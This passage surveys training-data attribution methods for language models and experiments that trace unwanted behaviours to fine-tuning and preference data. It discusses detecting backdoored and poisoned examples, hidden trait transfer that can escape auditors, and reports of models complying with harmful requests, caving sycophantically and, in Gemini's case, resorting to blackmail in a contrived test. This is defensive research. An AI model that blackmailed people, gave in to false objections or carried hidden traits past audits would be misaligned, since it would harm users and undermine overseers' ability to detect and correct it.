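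In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC to show that influence scores could feasibly be calculated for models with up to 52 billion parameters. It was less clear whether the scores were any good. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions did poorly in most settings. They attributed this to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian and to uncertainty over whether fine-tuning had converged, as the formula assumes. They also argued that a change in a model's weights need not correspond to a change in its behavior.

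### Comparing gradients

Other methods follow the training run or simplify the treatment of curvature. TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, starts from a single training step. A step on example $z$ changes the weights by $-\eta_t \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta_t)$, where $\theta_t$ are the weights at step $t$ and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) derives the effect of that step on the loss for another example, $q$. The loss falls by roughly the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn adds this up over a set of saved checkpoints, $C$:

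$$\text{TracIn}(z,q) = \sum_{t \in C} \eta_t\, \nabla_\theta L(q,\theta_t) \cdot \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta_t)$$

To investigate a harmful reply, the developer uses that reply as $q$. TracIn does not correct for curvature. Without that correction, the three examples in the table would score 6, 4 and −3, so A would rank first instead of B.

Full gradients are as long as the model's list of weights, which makes them expensive to store. *TRAK* (2023) shortens each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix, which roughly preserves dot products. It then estimates curvature from the shortened gradients. Its central calculation is

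$$\phi(q)^\top (\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1} \phi(z)$$

where $\phi(z)$ is the shortened gradient for $z$ and $\Phi$ stacks those of all the training examples.

*LESS* (2024) uses gradients of LoRA weights, saved at several checkpoints, and adjusts the training gradients to match the steps that the Adam optimizer would take. It compares directions by cosine similarity:

$$\text{LESS}(z,q) = \sum_{t \in C} \eta_t \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(q,\theta_t),\, \Gamma(z,\theta_t)\big)$$

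Here $\Gamma$ is the adjusted gradient. Cosine similarity ignores gradient length, so an example can't rank highly just because its gradient is large. LESS was originally designed to choose useful data, and training on the 5% of examples it selected often worked better than training on all of them.

Quirke and colleagues tested how well such scores predict the results of retraining. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 400 times on different subsets of the data, then compared the predicted results with the actual ones for 50 test passages. EK-FAC's predictions had an average correlation of 0.26 with the actual results. A compressed method called TrackStar reached 0.18, and SOURCE, which uses several checkpoints, reached 0.39. MAGIC, which calculates how every step of training affected the result, reached 0.98.

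MAGIC requires the developer to repeat the training run while saving enough information to work backward through it, which is realistic for fine-tuning. Quirke and colleagues applied it to a 7-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on 130 million tokens rich in biosecurity material. Removing the 10% of tokens with the highest scores raised the model's loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random removal.

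Gradient methods are less reliable at finding planted examples. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, fine-tuned three models on ordinary instructions mixed with harmful or backdoored examples. In the harmful-data test on Llama 2 7B, about 43 of the 100 examples ranked highest by LESS, a gradient method, were planted. In the backdoor test, only about nine were. Their method, RepT, found nearly all the planted examples in both tests. It compares examples using the activations at the end of the prompt together with the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the start of the response. However, the backdoor search starts from a response that already shows the planted behavior, so the investigator must first have found a working trigger.

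### Tracing a fault in OLMo 2's preference data

OLMo 2 7B learned an unwanted behavior that nobody had planted. Its SFT version refused harmful requests, but after DPO the model complied with some of them if they also contained an instruction about format. For example, it would write a message spreading false information about a competitor when asked to keep it under 50 words. Without such an instruction, the DPO version also refused.

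Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, searched the 378,000 preference pairs for the cause. They represented both the change in the model's behavior and the lesson in each training pair as directions in its activations:

1. They used another model, Grok 4, to write harmful requests with formatting instructions, and selected 150 that the SFT model refused and the DPO model answered.
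2. For each request, they ran both models' responses through the SFT model and averaged the activations over each response. They subtracted the SFT response's average from the DPO response's average, then averaged these differences over all 150 requests to get a probe, $b$.
3. For each preference pair, they did the same with the accepted and rejected responses, which gave a direction $d_i$.
4. They ranked the pairs by how closely $d_i$ pointed in the same direction as $b$.

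With $a(x,y)$ as the average activations for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the score for pair $i$ is

$$s_i = \cos(b,d_i) = \frac{b \cdot d_i}{\|b\|\,\|d_i\|}, \qquad d_i = a(x_i,y_i^+) - a(x_i,y_i^-)$$

where $y_i^+$ is the accepted response and $y_i^-$ is the rejected one. As a check, Xiao and Aranguri added $b$ to the SFT model's activations. The model then complied with harmful requests, but only those with formatting instructions, so the probe seemed to capture this particular behavior.

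In the highest-ranked pair, which scored 0.59, the accepted response was crude comedy about a real football player and the rejected response was a refusal. In the lowest-ranked pair, which scored −0.63, the accepted response was a refusal and the rejected response was an elaborate insult.

Xiao and Aranguri compared the probe with two other rankings. One was a version of LESS adapted to DPO. For the other, they had GPT-5-mini rate the toxicity of both responses in each pair, then ranked the pairs by how much more toxic the accepted response was than the rejected one. A judge like this doesn't need the model's activations or gradients, but it measures only what an example appears to teach.

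Each ranking was tested by changing the data and repeating DPO from the SFT checkpoint. On 120 requests from real chat logs, removing the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest reduced harmful responses by 63%, more than either alternative did. The alternatives did better when few pairs were removed. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on those pairs instead of removing them reduced harmful responses by 78%, with a small loss on a mathematics test. Twenty language models had written the responses in the dataset, and removing the data from the four worst reduced harmful responses by 84%, with no loss on the mathematics test.

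Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing with the probe, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the judge. The $30 does not include building the probe. To find suitable requests, Xiao and Aranguri sampled about 3.2 million responses from the two models and had GPT-5-mini score them. Each retraining run also costs money, whichever method produced the ranking.

Changing the preference data changed the retrained model, which is strong evidence that the data contributed to the behavior. But removing 30,000 pairs, or 8% of the dataset, left more than a third of the behavior in place, so the cause was less concentrated than a planted backdoor's would be. Dropping four source models had a strong effect, which also suggests that a developer should check simple groupings of the data, such as who or what wrote it, before ranking individual examples.

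Goodfire later applied a related approach to Olmo 3, as Ai2 (2026) describes in *How Goodfire used Ai2's open post-training stack to trace unwanted model behavior*. Before a full training run, the researchers used the preference data to predict which behaviors training would strengthen. They traced part of an increase in harmful compliance to individual preference pairs. They also found that training had made the model more willing to write stories about characters whose flatulence kills fish, a behavior nobody would have thought to test for.

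The probe method does not work on every behavior. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that removing the 60,000 highest-ranked pairs did not reduce sycophancy.

### From influence functions to probes

Probes are fast because they skip most of the calculation in an influence function. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) identifies which parts probes skip.

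Ordinary influence functions start from particular responses, so they can favor training examples that share those responses' wording or subject. Concept Influence addresses this weakness by using a direction in the model's activations that represents the behavior. In one case, a model's answer about taking violent revenge also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. An ordinary influence function ranked material on legal terms and tax relief highly, while Concept Influence found material on oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

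The formula replaces $f$ with $v \cdot a(x;\theta)$, which measures how strongly the activations for a test prompt $x$ point along $v$:

$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta\big(v \cdot a(x;\theta)\big)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

This is as slow to compute as an ordinary influence function, but Kowal and colleagues simplify it. They treat $H$ as the identity matrix, which ignores curvature, and do the same with the matrix that relates changes in activations on the training example to changes on the test prompt. This leaves $-v \cdot \nabla_a L(z)$, which measures how far training on $z$ would push the activations along $v$.

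That push roughly follows the difference between the training response $y$ and the response $y'$ that the model would have written itself. Substituting this difference gives a score called projection difference, which already existed in work on persona vectors, directions that represent character traits:

$$v \cdot [a(x,y) - a(x,y')]$$

Dropping the second term leaves $v \cdot a(x,y)$, known as the vector filter. It is faster because the model doesn't have to generate any responses, but it can give a high score to text that the model would have produced anyway. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, 142 with projection difference and 57 with the vector filter. The Concept Influence figure excludes the time needed to approximate the inverse Hessian.

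Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings on emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each of which mixed ordinary examples equally with one kind of bad example: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or faulty mathematics. They then removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and had a judge rate how "evil" its answers were. On all four datasets, filtering with Concept Influence reduced the evil score more than filtering with ordinary influence functions did. With insecure code, training on only the highest-ranked 10% to 20% of examples raised the score from about 1% to about 10%.

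The faster methods worked well on opinions and medical advice, but on faulty mathematics the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to identify the harmful examples. A wrong sum contains nothing overtly evil, so the model's activations on it may have little in common with the trait that training on it eventually produces. Kowal and colleagues therefore recommend gradient methods when the training data differs greatly from the behavior, and probes when the two are similar.

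Another experiment used real conversations written by volunteers. Training Qwen2-7B on all of the English data raised its score on a conversation test from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same conversation score and an evil score of 0.8. Matching the conversation score with so little data is impressive, though training on all of the data had caused only a small amount of harm.

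### When every example is bad

Filtering is less effective when a whole dataset teaches the unwanted behavior. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a version of Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45% of the model's answers to general questions were then misaligned. They next tried different ways of choosing a fifth of the examples to remove, and retrained the model 12 times for each.

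Removing a random fifth of the training examples made almost no difference to the rate of misalignment. Removing the fifth that EK-FAC ranked most influential reduced it to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%, so the ranking at least partly reflected which examples caused the misalignment. Removing the examples that WildGuard, a harmfulness classifier, rated most harmful had no significant effect.

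When the researchers mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, while EK-FAC made more mistakes. EK-FAC's ranking was still at least as useful for filtering. How harmful an example looks is not the same as how much it changes the model, which is a reason to be cautious about relying only on a judge that reads the data.

Even so, the best filter left almost 90% of the misalignment in place. Training on a random 5% of the dataset produced about as much misalignment as training on all of it, although the rate ranged from about 20% to 60% when the researchers chose the 5% deliberately. The most influential examples also differed from one model to another. Scores computed on one model helped to filter data for others, but not as well as each model's own scores.

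### Rewriting influential examples

Luo and colleagues found a better use for influential examples than deleting them. In experiments from September 2026, they studied abstention, a model's tendency to say that it cannot answer a question. They used influence functions to rank the SFT data for four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, then selected the 2.5% of examples predicted to encourage abstention most and the 2.5% predicted to discourage it most.

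The researchers retrained each model after deleting the selected examples, doubling their weight or rewriting their responses. One selected prompt asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the original response compared them anyway. The rewritten response declined to answer. In other runs, they rewrote responses to encourage answering instead. They kept the order of the training data fixed so that reshuffling could not explain any difference in the results.

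Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, even though influence functions are meant to predict the effects of these changes. Rewriting examples moved abstention in the intended direction in all four models, and worked substantially better on influential examples than on randomly chosen ones. Luo and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they tested safety refusals.

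Deleting a training example may have little effect because the remaining data can teach the same behavior. Rewriting the response instead trains the model against that behavior. The OLMo 2 results fit this explanation, since swapping the labels on training pairs reduced harmful compliance more than deleting those pairs did. But a successful rewrite is weaker evidence of the behavior's source than a successful deletion, because the new response could reduce the behavior even if the old one didn't cause it. This may not matter to a developer who mainly wants to correct the model.

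### How far the methods agree

Two attribution methods can produce quite different lists of suspect examples from the same training data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, November 2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from separate models, or word overlap.

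Methods of the same kind agreed moderately on how to rank the training data. Agreement between different kinds was low and varied by task but was stable across models. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two examples another method would rank higher. They suggest that different kinds of method do similarly well on practical tests because they order many pairs of examples the same way, even though their full rankings differ.

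Two gradient methods may share the same error, so their agreement confirms little. Agreement between a gradient method and a probe is more informative, but retraining the model on changed data is still the best test.

Attribution is also less accurate when the cause is spread over more examples. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on made-up facts about computer functions, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. They measured recall, the share of those documents that a method ranked at the top. When they increased the number of documents per fact from one to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45.

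Part of the problem was that only a few tokens in each document carried the fact, and standard methods average over all of them. The usual loss also gives little weight to tokens that the model has learned well. If $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct token, then

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{CE}} = (1-p)\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{nlo}}$$

where $L_{\text{CE}} = -\log p$ is the usual loss and $L_{\text{nlo}} = -\log[p/(1-p)]$ is an alternative. As $p$ approaches 1, the usual gradient shrinks toward zero, so the best-learned evidence almost disappears from the score.

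Yu and colleagues switched to the alternative loss and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact, this raised the recall of a simple gradient comparison from 0.01 to 1.00. But facts are easier to trace than many behaviors because the evidence for a fact is in a few identifiable words, which is also why an ordinary keyword search did well in the same experiments.

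### Attribution at the scale of pretraining

The largest search in these studies covered a pretraining corpus of 160 billion tokens. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the corpus and used TrackStar to search all 365 million of the corpus's passages. Olmo 3's pretraining data is about 37 times as large as that corpus.

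Storage is the first difficulty. According to Heo and colleagues, one uncompressed gradient for a model of this size takes up 16 gigabytes, so 365 million of them would need almost six million terabytes. TrackStar compresses each gradient as follows:

$$G(z) = R^{-1/2} P_d \frac{\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)}{\sqrt{V}}$$

$V$ contains the typical squared gradient for each weight, and dividing by its square root stops a few weights from dominating. $P_d$ is a random matrix that compresses the result to $d = 65{,}536$ numbers. $R$ corrects for curvature and makes features that all the test questions share, such as their template, count for less. The influence of a passage on a question is the cosine similarity between their compressed gradients.

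Chang and colleagues tested the passages that TrackStar had found by giving the finished model one additional training step on each top-ranked passage and checking whether the correct answer became more likely. TrackStar's passages raised that probability more than those from other methods, although keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the relevant fact. The passages can therefore strengthen an answer in the finished model, but the researchers could not retrain the model without them, so it is unknown whether the model would otherwise have failed to learn the answer.

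More recent work has reduced the storage and time needed for these searches, mostly for fine-tuning data. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compressed a 70-billion-parameter model's gradients for 3.8 million supervised fine-tuning examples into about 1.4 terabytes, and could then process 1,000 queries in 14 minutes. They checked those results with the same kind of additional training step, and did their retraining tests on GPT-2. Heo and colleagues reduced storage to less than 16 kilobytes per example for OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. At that scale they measured how well the compressed scores matched uncompressed ones, which does not show that either set identifies causes.

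Researchers run tests that involve retraining only on smaller models, mainly because these tests take a lot of compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours for such tests. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced components of a 7-billion-parameter model to training data in 384 GPU-hours, but its main retraining tests used models with at most 160 million parameters.

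*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Coalson and colleagues traced toxic language in a 160-million-parameter model trained on 1 billion tokens. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest EK-FAC scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

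The document scores had failed to separate toxic passages from common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. Coalson and colleagues corrected for this, then penalized about 2% of the tokens during training instead of removing documents. This reduced toxicity by a factor of four to ten in models with up to 1 billion parameters, while their fluency stayed within the normal range. Penalizing tokens chosen with the smallest model also worked for the larger ones, so a developer might be able to search with a small model before training a large one. However, all the models learned from the same corpus, and Matlin and colleagues note that nobody has yet shown that the pattern carries over to another corpus.

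## When removing the identified data leaves the behavior in place

Ranking the training data helps only if removing the highest-ranked examples changes how the retrained model behaves. Removing the top-ranked 8% of preference pairs reduced OLMo 2's compliance with harmful requests by 63%. In 2026, Rosser and Lee tried the same approach on seven behaviors of Olmo 3 7B, removing 5% or 10% of the fine-tuning data. Contrary to their expectations, it worked for only one behavior, refusing harmful requests, and mostly failed for the other six.

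### Filtering Olmo 3's fine-tuning data

Each test of a filter requires a new training run, so Rosser and Lee approximated Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with less compute. They started from the checkpoint after mid-training, the stage between pretraining and SFT that uses selected material, and trained a LoRA on about 25,000 documents. These were a 1% sample of the SFT data for the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before it answers.

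They chose behaviors that seemed to appear during SFT:

- using bold type and other heavy formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal
- leaning toward the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behavior, they wrote 100 test questions and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the answers against a rubric. They then ranked all 25,000 documents with EK-FAC and three other methods. The first used a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, to rate each document. The second used a probe to measure how closely a document's activations resembled those of responses written to show the behavior. The third compared how fine-tuning had shifted the model's activations on a document with how it had shifted them on the test questions.

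For each ranking, the researchers retrained from the same checkpoint after deleting the top 10% of documents, and in a second round the top 25%. They compared the results with those from deleting the same number of documents at random. Except on refusal, the targeted deletions generally did no better than the random ones. The probe's apparent success on ethical frameworks came from a run that failed to produce an assistant, as the retrained model scored like the mid-trained checkpoint on all the other behaviors too.

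The most striking case is the phrase "your feelings are valid". Fewer than 0.2% of the documents, or about 50, contain "valid" with a word like "feeling" or "concern", and only 1.2%, about 300, contain the word "feeling". A 10% filter deletes 2,500 documents, which could easily include all of these, but the retrained models validated feelings as often as before.

For both-sides framing, the researchers also kept removing more documents in the order the judge had ranked them. The behavior declined at the same rate as when they removed documents in random order.

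Rosser and Lee could test bold type without ranking the training data, because a simple script can find every bold mark. They stripped the marks from the data and retrained, but the share of answers containing bold did not fall. This is more surprising than a failed deletion, because the cleaned documents should have taught the model to write without bold, and Luo and colleagues had changed how often models abstained by rewriting examples. Somebody should replicate the result before relying on it.

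The researchers also trained one copy of the mid-trained model only on coding problems and another only on reasoning and science problems. Either kind of data brought out most of the behaviors, including both-sides framing and the liberal lean. Bold type and validation of feelings were weaker in these models, and refusal did not increase.

Refusal therefore seemed to depend on particular documents. To check this, the researchers took the 25% of documents that the judge or the probe ranked highest for refusal and added them to the coding data. Refusal returned, at a higher level than in the model trained on everything except the top 10%. Since removing the documents had also weakened refusal, this is good evidence that they were a cause.

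### The same methods on data known to be bad

The filters might have failed because the rankings were poor. To check, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Each method then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest. The researchers asked each retrained model eight questions, 100 times each, and counted the misaligned answers:

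| Method of removal | Misaligned answers (%) | Share of bad examples removed (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing removed | 18.72 | 0 |
| Random | 13.94 | 50.3 |
| EK-FAC | 12.15 | 70.8 |
| Activation shift | 6.14 | 67.6 |
| Probe | 2.65 | 76.4 |
| Judge model | 0.00 | 97.3 |
| Known labels | 0.00 | 100.0 |

The judge and the probe worked well here, and they were also the best methods for refusal. EK-FAC barely beat random removal, even though it removed more of the bad examples than the activation method did. Either the examples it left behind had unusually strong effects, or chance differences between training runs explain some of the gap.

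Only the financial advice in this mixture causes misalignment, so a filter that finds nearly all of it solves the problem. That cause is concentrated, whereas the cause in the Olmo 3 data is diffuse, and whatever remains after filtering is still enough to produce the behavior. When a cause is concentrated, removing the top documents in a good ranking has more effect than removing a random sample of the same size, but when it is diffuse, removing any large sample has about the same effect.

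However, the control was easier than the real task because financial advice is easy to tell apart from general conversation, and the researchers knew that exactly half of the data was bad. A method could pass this test and still miss 50 subtle documents among 25,000. The researchers also told the judge to look for signs such as deference and hedging and to give ordinary helpful answers a zero, which makes sense for bad advice but not for bold type. So the control shows that the methods work in principle, but not that they were sensitive enough for the Olmo 3 data. The coding-only runs are stronger evidence of a diffuse cause because they don't depend on a ranking.

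### Taught by everything, or there already

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. The first is that SFT may teach these behaviors through faint signals in nearly all of its documents. The second is that the mid-trained model may already have the behaviors as part of an assistant persona, a character it learned to imitate from earlier data. SFT may then only make the model play that character consistently. On this second explanation, coding problems bring out the liberal lean because they are also written in an assistant's voice.

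They tested the second explanation by making the mid-trained model act more like an assistant without further training. In one test they began its reasoning with "Okay,", which is how it often starts anyway. In another they counted only answers a user could accept as coming from an assistant. Both adjustments brought its scores closer to those of the fine-tuned model, and for some behaviors the difference disappeared. A clear gap remained for bold type, validation and refusal, the three behaviors coding data had brought out least.

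They also took responses in which the published Olmo 3 model showed a behavior, cut them off just before the behavior appeared, and had both the published and the mid-trained model continue them. The mid-trained model also showed most of the behaviors. Validation and refusal were the exceptions, so SFT probably taught them.

Olmo 3's mid-training is a plausible source for the rest. It includes training data from Tülu 3, some of which the developers later reused for SFT. To see how much mid-training mattered, the researchers repeated parts of the experiment from the pretrained checkpoint, before mid-training. After four times as much training, that model acted as a coherent assistant with mostly the same behaviors. Filtering worked somewhat better than before, especially for validation at the 10% level, and coding-only training produced a weaker version of the assistant behaviors. Both changes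 fit the persona explanation, but they are hard to interpret because models that scored lower on a behavior were often also worse assistants.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also makes the explanation more credible. It reports that text about AI in a model's pretraining data affects how aligned the model is, and that post-training weakens this effect but does not eliminate it.

The persona explanation fits most of the seven behaviors, but not validation of feelings. SFT seems to have taught that behavior, yet filtering the SFT data did not remove it. Both explanations may be right, for different behaviors. The distinction matters to a developer because a behavior that came from mid-training could still have a concentrated cause in data that nobody searched.

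The experiment's scale limits what it can establish. The imitation model gave a usable assistant answer only 49% of the time, compared with 14.5% for the mid-trained model and 98% for the published one. Its behavior scores therefore partly measure whether it gave a usable answer. With 100 questions per behavior, the tests could also miss a modest effect.

### Replacing responses instead of deleting them

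Filtering SFT data has also disappointed developers of much larger models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026) reports that Gemini models with only pretraining and SFT behave much like the finished products on safety tests. If filtering worked, SFT data would therefore be an attractive place to fix a problem.

Google DeepMind investigated why removing the identified data often doesn't remove the behavior, using two odd traits of Gemini 3 Flash. The model sometimes doubts that the year is 2026, and it sometimes resorts to blackmail in a highly contrived test. The team fine-tuned the pretrained version of the model on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data, changing only the source of the responses. The fine-tuned model acquired both traits when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses, but largely did not when the team used Olmo 3's original responses, which came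 from two other companies' models.

The team then looked for a subset of prompts that controlled each trait. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, one of the two responses mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's responses with Olmo's on those prompts alone removed the date confusion, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The results for blackmail were similar with 540 prompts that involved roleplay. Gemini's responses on either subset were also enough to produce the corresponding trait when all the other responses came from Olmo.

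Google DeepMind calls this leakage. When a developer deletes the examples most directly related to a trait, the student has no direct examples of how to behave in those situations, so it generalizes from the teacher's other responses. Replacing the deleted responses gives it different examples to learn from. This may also be why swapping the labels on OLMo 2's preference pairs worked better than deleting the pairs. A cause can therefore seem spread across the data when a developer tests it by deletion, even though a small set of replacements would control the behavior.

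The team also points out that attribution works poorly in such cases, for the same reason it struggles with duplicates. If any large enough part of the dataset can cause the behavior, even a perfectly accurate ranking of training examples is useless for filtering.

A third trait, Gemini's expressions of distress when a user repeatedly told it that it was wrong, behaved differently. Changing the prompts made these expressions rarer, but changing the model that wrote the responses made little difference. The team did not establish why.

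### Sycophancy in neutral preference data

Preference training can spread the cause of a behavior even more thinly across the data. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (August 2026), Blank, Ying and colleagues asked models 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study could answer, then objected to the correct answers in 11 ways. Olmo 3 7B abandoned 12% of its correct answers after SFT and 32% after DPO.

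Yang and colleagues had found only a small increase at this stage, but their test clearly measured something different, since the same SFT model scored five times as high on it. For Tülu 3, both groups found that preference training slightly reduced this kind of sycophancy.

In about half of Olmo 3's preference pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, writes the preferred response and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, writes the rejected response. The student is supposed to learn from the difference in quality, but the large model is also 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to an objection. When Blank and colleagues trained on these pairs alone, sycophancy reached 35%. It fell to 0.6% when they swapped the labels so that the small model's responses were preferred.

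The mathematics of DPO suggests why. DPO behaves as if each response $y$ had a reward, and if one model $C$ writes all the preferred responses and another model $R$ writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is

$$\ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

where $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ are the probabilities that each model would write $y$. This reward is high for anything that $C$ does more often than $R$, whether or not it makes a response better. If $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the two models' rates of sycophancy, then $\ln(s_C/s_R)$ should predict how sycophantic the student becomes. Across 15 pairs of teachers from three model families, this ratio explained 76% of the variation in the students' sycophancy.

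The data contains no obvious examples of the behavior. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, and a text search found 11 in which a user corrects a fact, none of which shows sycophantic agreement. A judge model found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of preferred responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, that response was preferred 10.6% of the time, so a reader would expect this data to make a model slightly less sycophantic.

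Removing the pairs that a probe ranked highest had not helped, and choosing pairs to increase sycophancy had little effect either. Blank and colleagues trained one model on the 25,000 pairs that should most strongly encourage sycophancy and another on 25,000 random pairs, and the first was at most three percentage points more sycophantic. About 75,000 random pairs from the Qwen half were enough to reproduce the full effect, so a developer could discard more than 70% of the whole dataset and the model would still be just as sycophantic.

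This is the best evidence of a diffuse cause in a real training recipe, because swapping the labels shows that the data as a whole controls the behavior, and filtering shows that no small subset of it does. The result covers models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of sycophancy.

Human preference data may be different. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) graded responses in three such datasets and found that the preferred ones were somewhat more validating on average, though ties were common. The pressure toward agreement was uneven and often strongest where agreeing was appropriate. A developer might be able to find and change the parts of such data that reward unjustified agreement, but the grading alone does not show that this would fix a model.

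### How unrelated examples carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues found that a student model picked up a preference for owls from training on number sequences its teacher had generated. This effect, called subliminal learning, is the extreme case of training data that looks unrelated to the behavior it produces.

An instruction to love owls slightly changes the probabilities of all the teacher's tokens, including digits. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reviews several accounts of how the preference then passes to the student. Zur and colleagues argue that some tokens are entangled, so that making "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely. Schrodi and colleagues trace the effect to the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different digits. When they excluded those positions from training, the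 effect disappeared.

The student then has to reproduce a slightly unusual pattern of digits. If it started from the same weights as the teacher, adopting the teacher's preference is a simple way to do that. No single sequence contains anything a filter could recognize as being about owls.

Ordinary preference pairs can carry a trait in the same way. A method called logit-linear selection, which Blank and colleagues used to choose their 25,000 pairs, scores each pair by how much a system prompt $s$ would shift a teacher model toward the preferred response:

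$$w = \big[\log \pi(r^+ \mid p, s) - \log \pi(r^- \mid p, s)\big] - \big[\log \pi(r^+ \mid p) - \log \pi(r^- \mid p)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the user's prompt, $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the preferred and rejected responses, and $\pi$ gives the teacher's probabilities. Suppose $s$ is "You really love owls" and a pair compares two answers about budgeting. If the instruction makes the preferred answer even slightly more likely relative to the rejected one, $w$ is positive. Training on one such pair has almost no effect, but training on thousands of them can have the same effect as the instruction.

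Researchers disagree about how fragile subliminal learning is. LoRA replaces each original weight matrix $W_0$ with

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the small trained matrices, $\alpha$ sets the size of the change, and the rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the change can take. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues showed that the first finding came from using one learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the learning rate separately, the lowest ranks transferred the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time, and a student that had trained all its weights did so 3% of the time.

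Full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly once the researchers supplied 500,000 sequences. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) likewise found that transfer does not require LoRA when the teacher's bias comes from a vector added to its activations. So subliminal learning is not an artifact of LoRA, but whether the same data transfers a behavior can vary from one training run to another.

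Whether a test detects the trait can also depend on the system prompt. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, a student named the wolf 50.4% of the time when the test used the same system prompt as training, but only 12.9% of the time with an empty one, compared with 8.9% for the original model. An auditor who tests with the wrong system prompt could miss the trait almost entirely.

These results matter for the Olmo 3 filtering experiment, which used a rank-64 LoRA. If faint signals cause Olmo 3's habits, the LoRA may have picked up more of them than full fine-tuning on the same 25,000 documents would have. But the real SFT run uses about 100 times as much data, and more data also strengthens hidden transfer, so it is unclear whether the small experiment overstates or understates the problem.

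Subliminal learning in its original form is probably not the main explanation for Olmo 3, because it is strongest when teacher and student share a base model, and Olmo 3's SFT responses came from other companies' models. Google DeepMind makes a similar argument about Gemini 3 Flash, which did not start from the same weights as its teacher. But signals in ordinary text and preference pairs do pass between different models, and some of these signals may be subtle meaning that a careful reader could find.

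### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the data that could have caused a behavior are rollouts, the responses that the model wrote during training. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) built BehaviorTrace to test whether gradient methods can find the rollouts that taught a behavior. The behavior was answering the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Ten SFT examples introduced it to a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning then strengthened it.

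The algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of responses to each prompt, four in this case. It gives each response an advantage, which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the response's reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. During the first 200 steps, Nautiyal gave a bonus to some of the responses that contained "QZXBT", which made the boosted responses the known cause of the behavior. In earlier runs with a closely matched design, removing the boosted responses and retraining lowered the rate of the behavior by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other responses did not change it.

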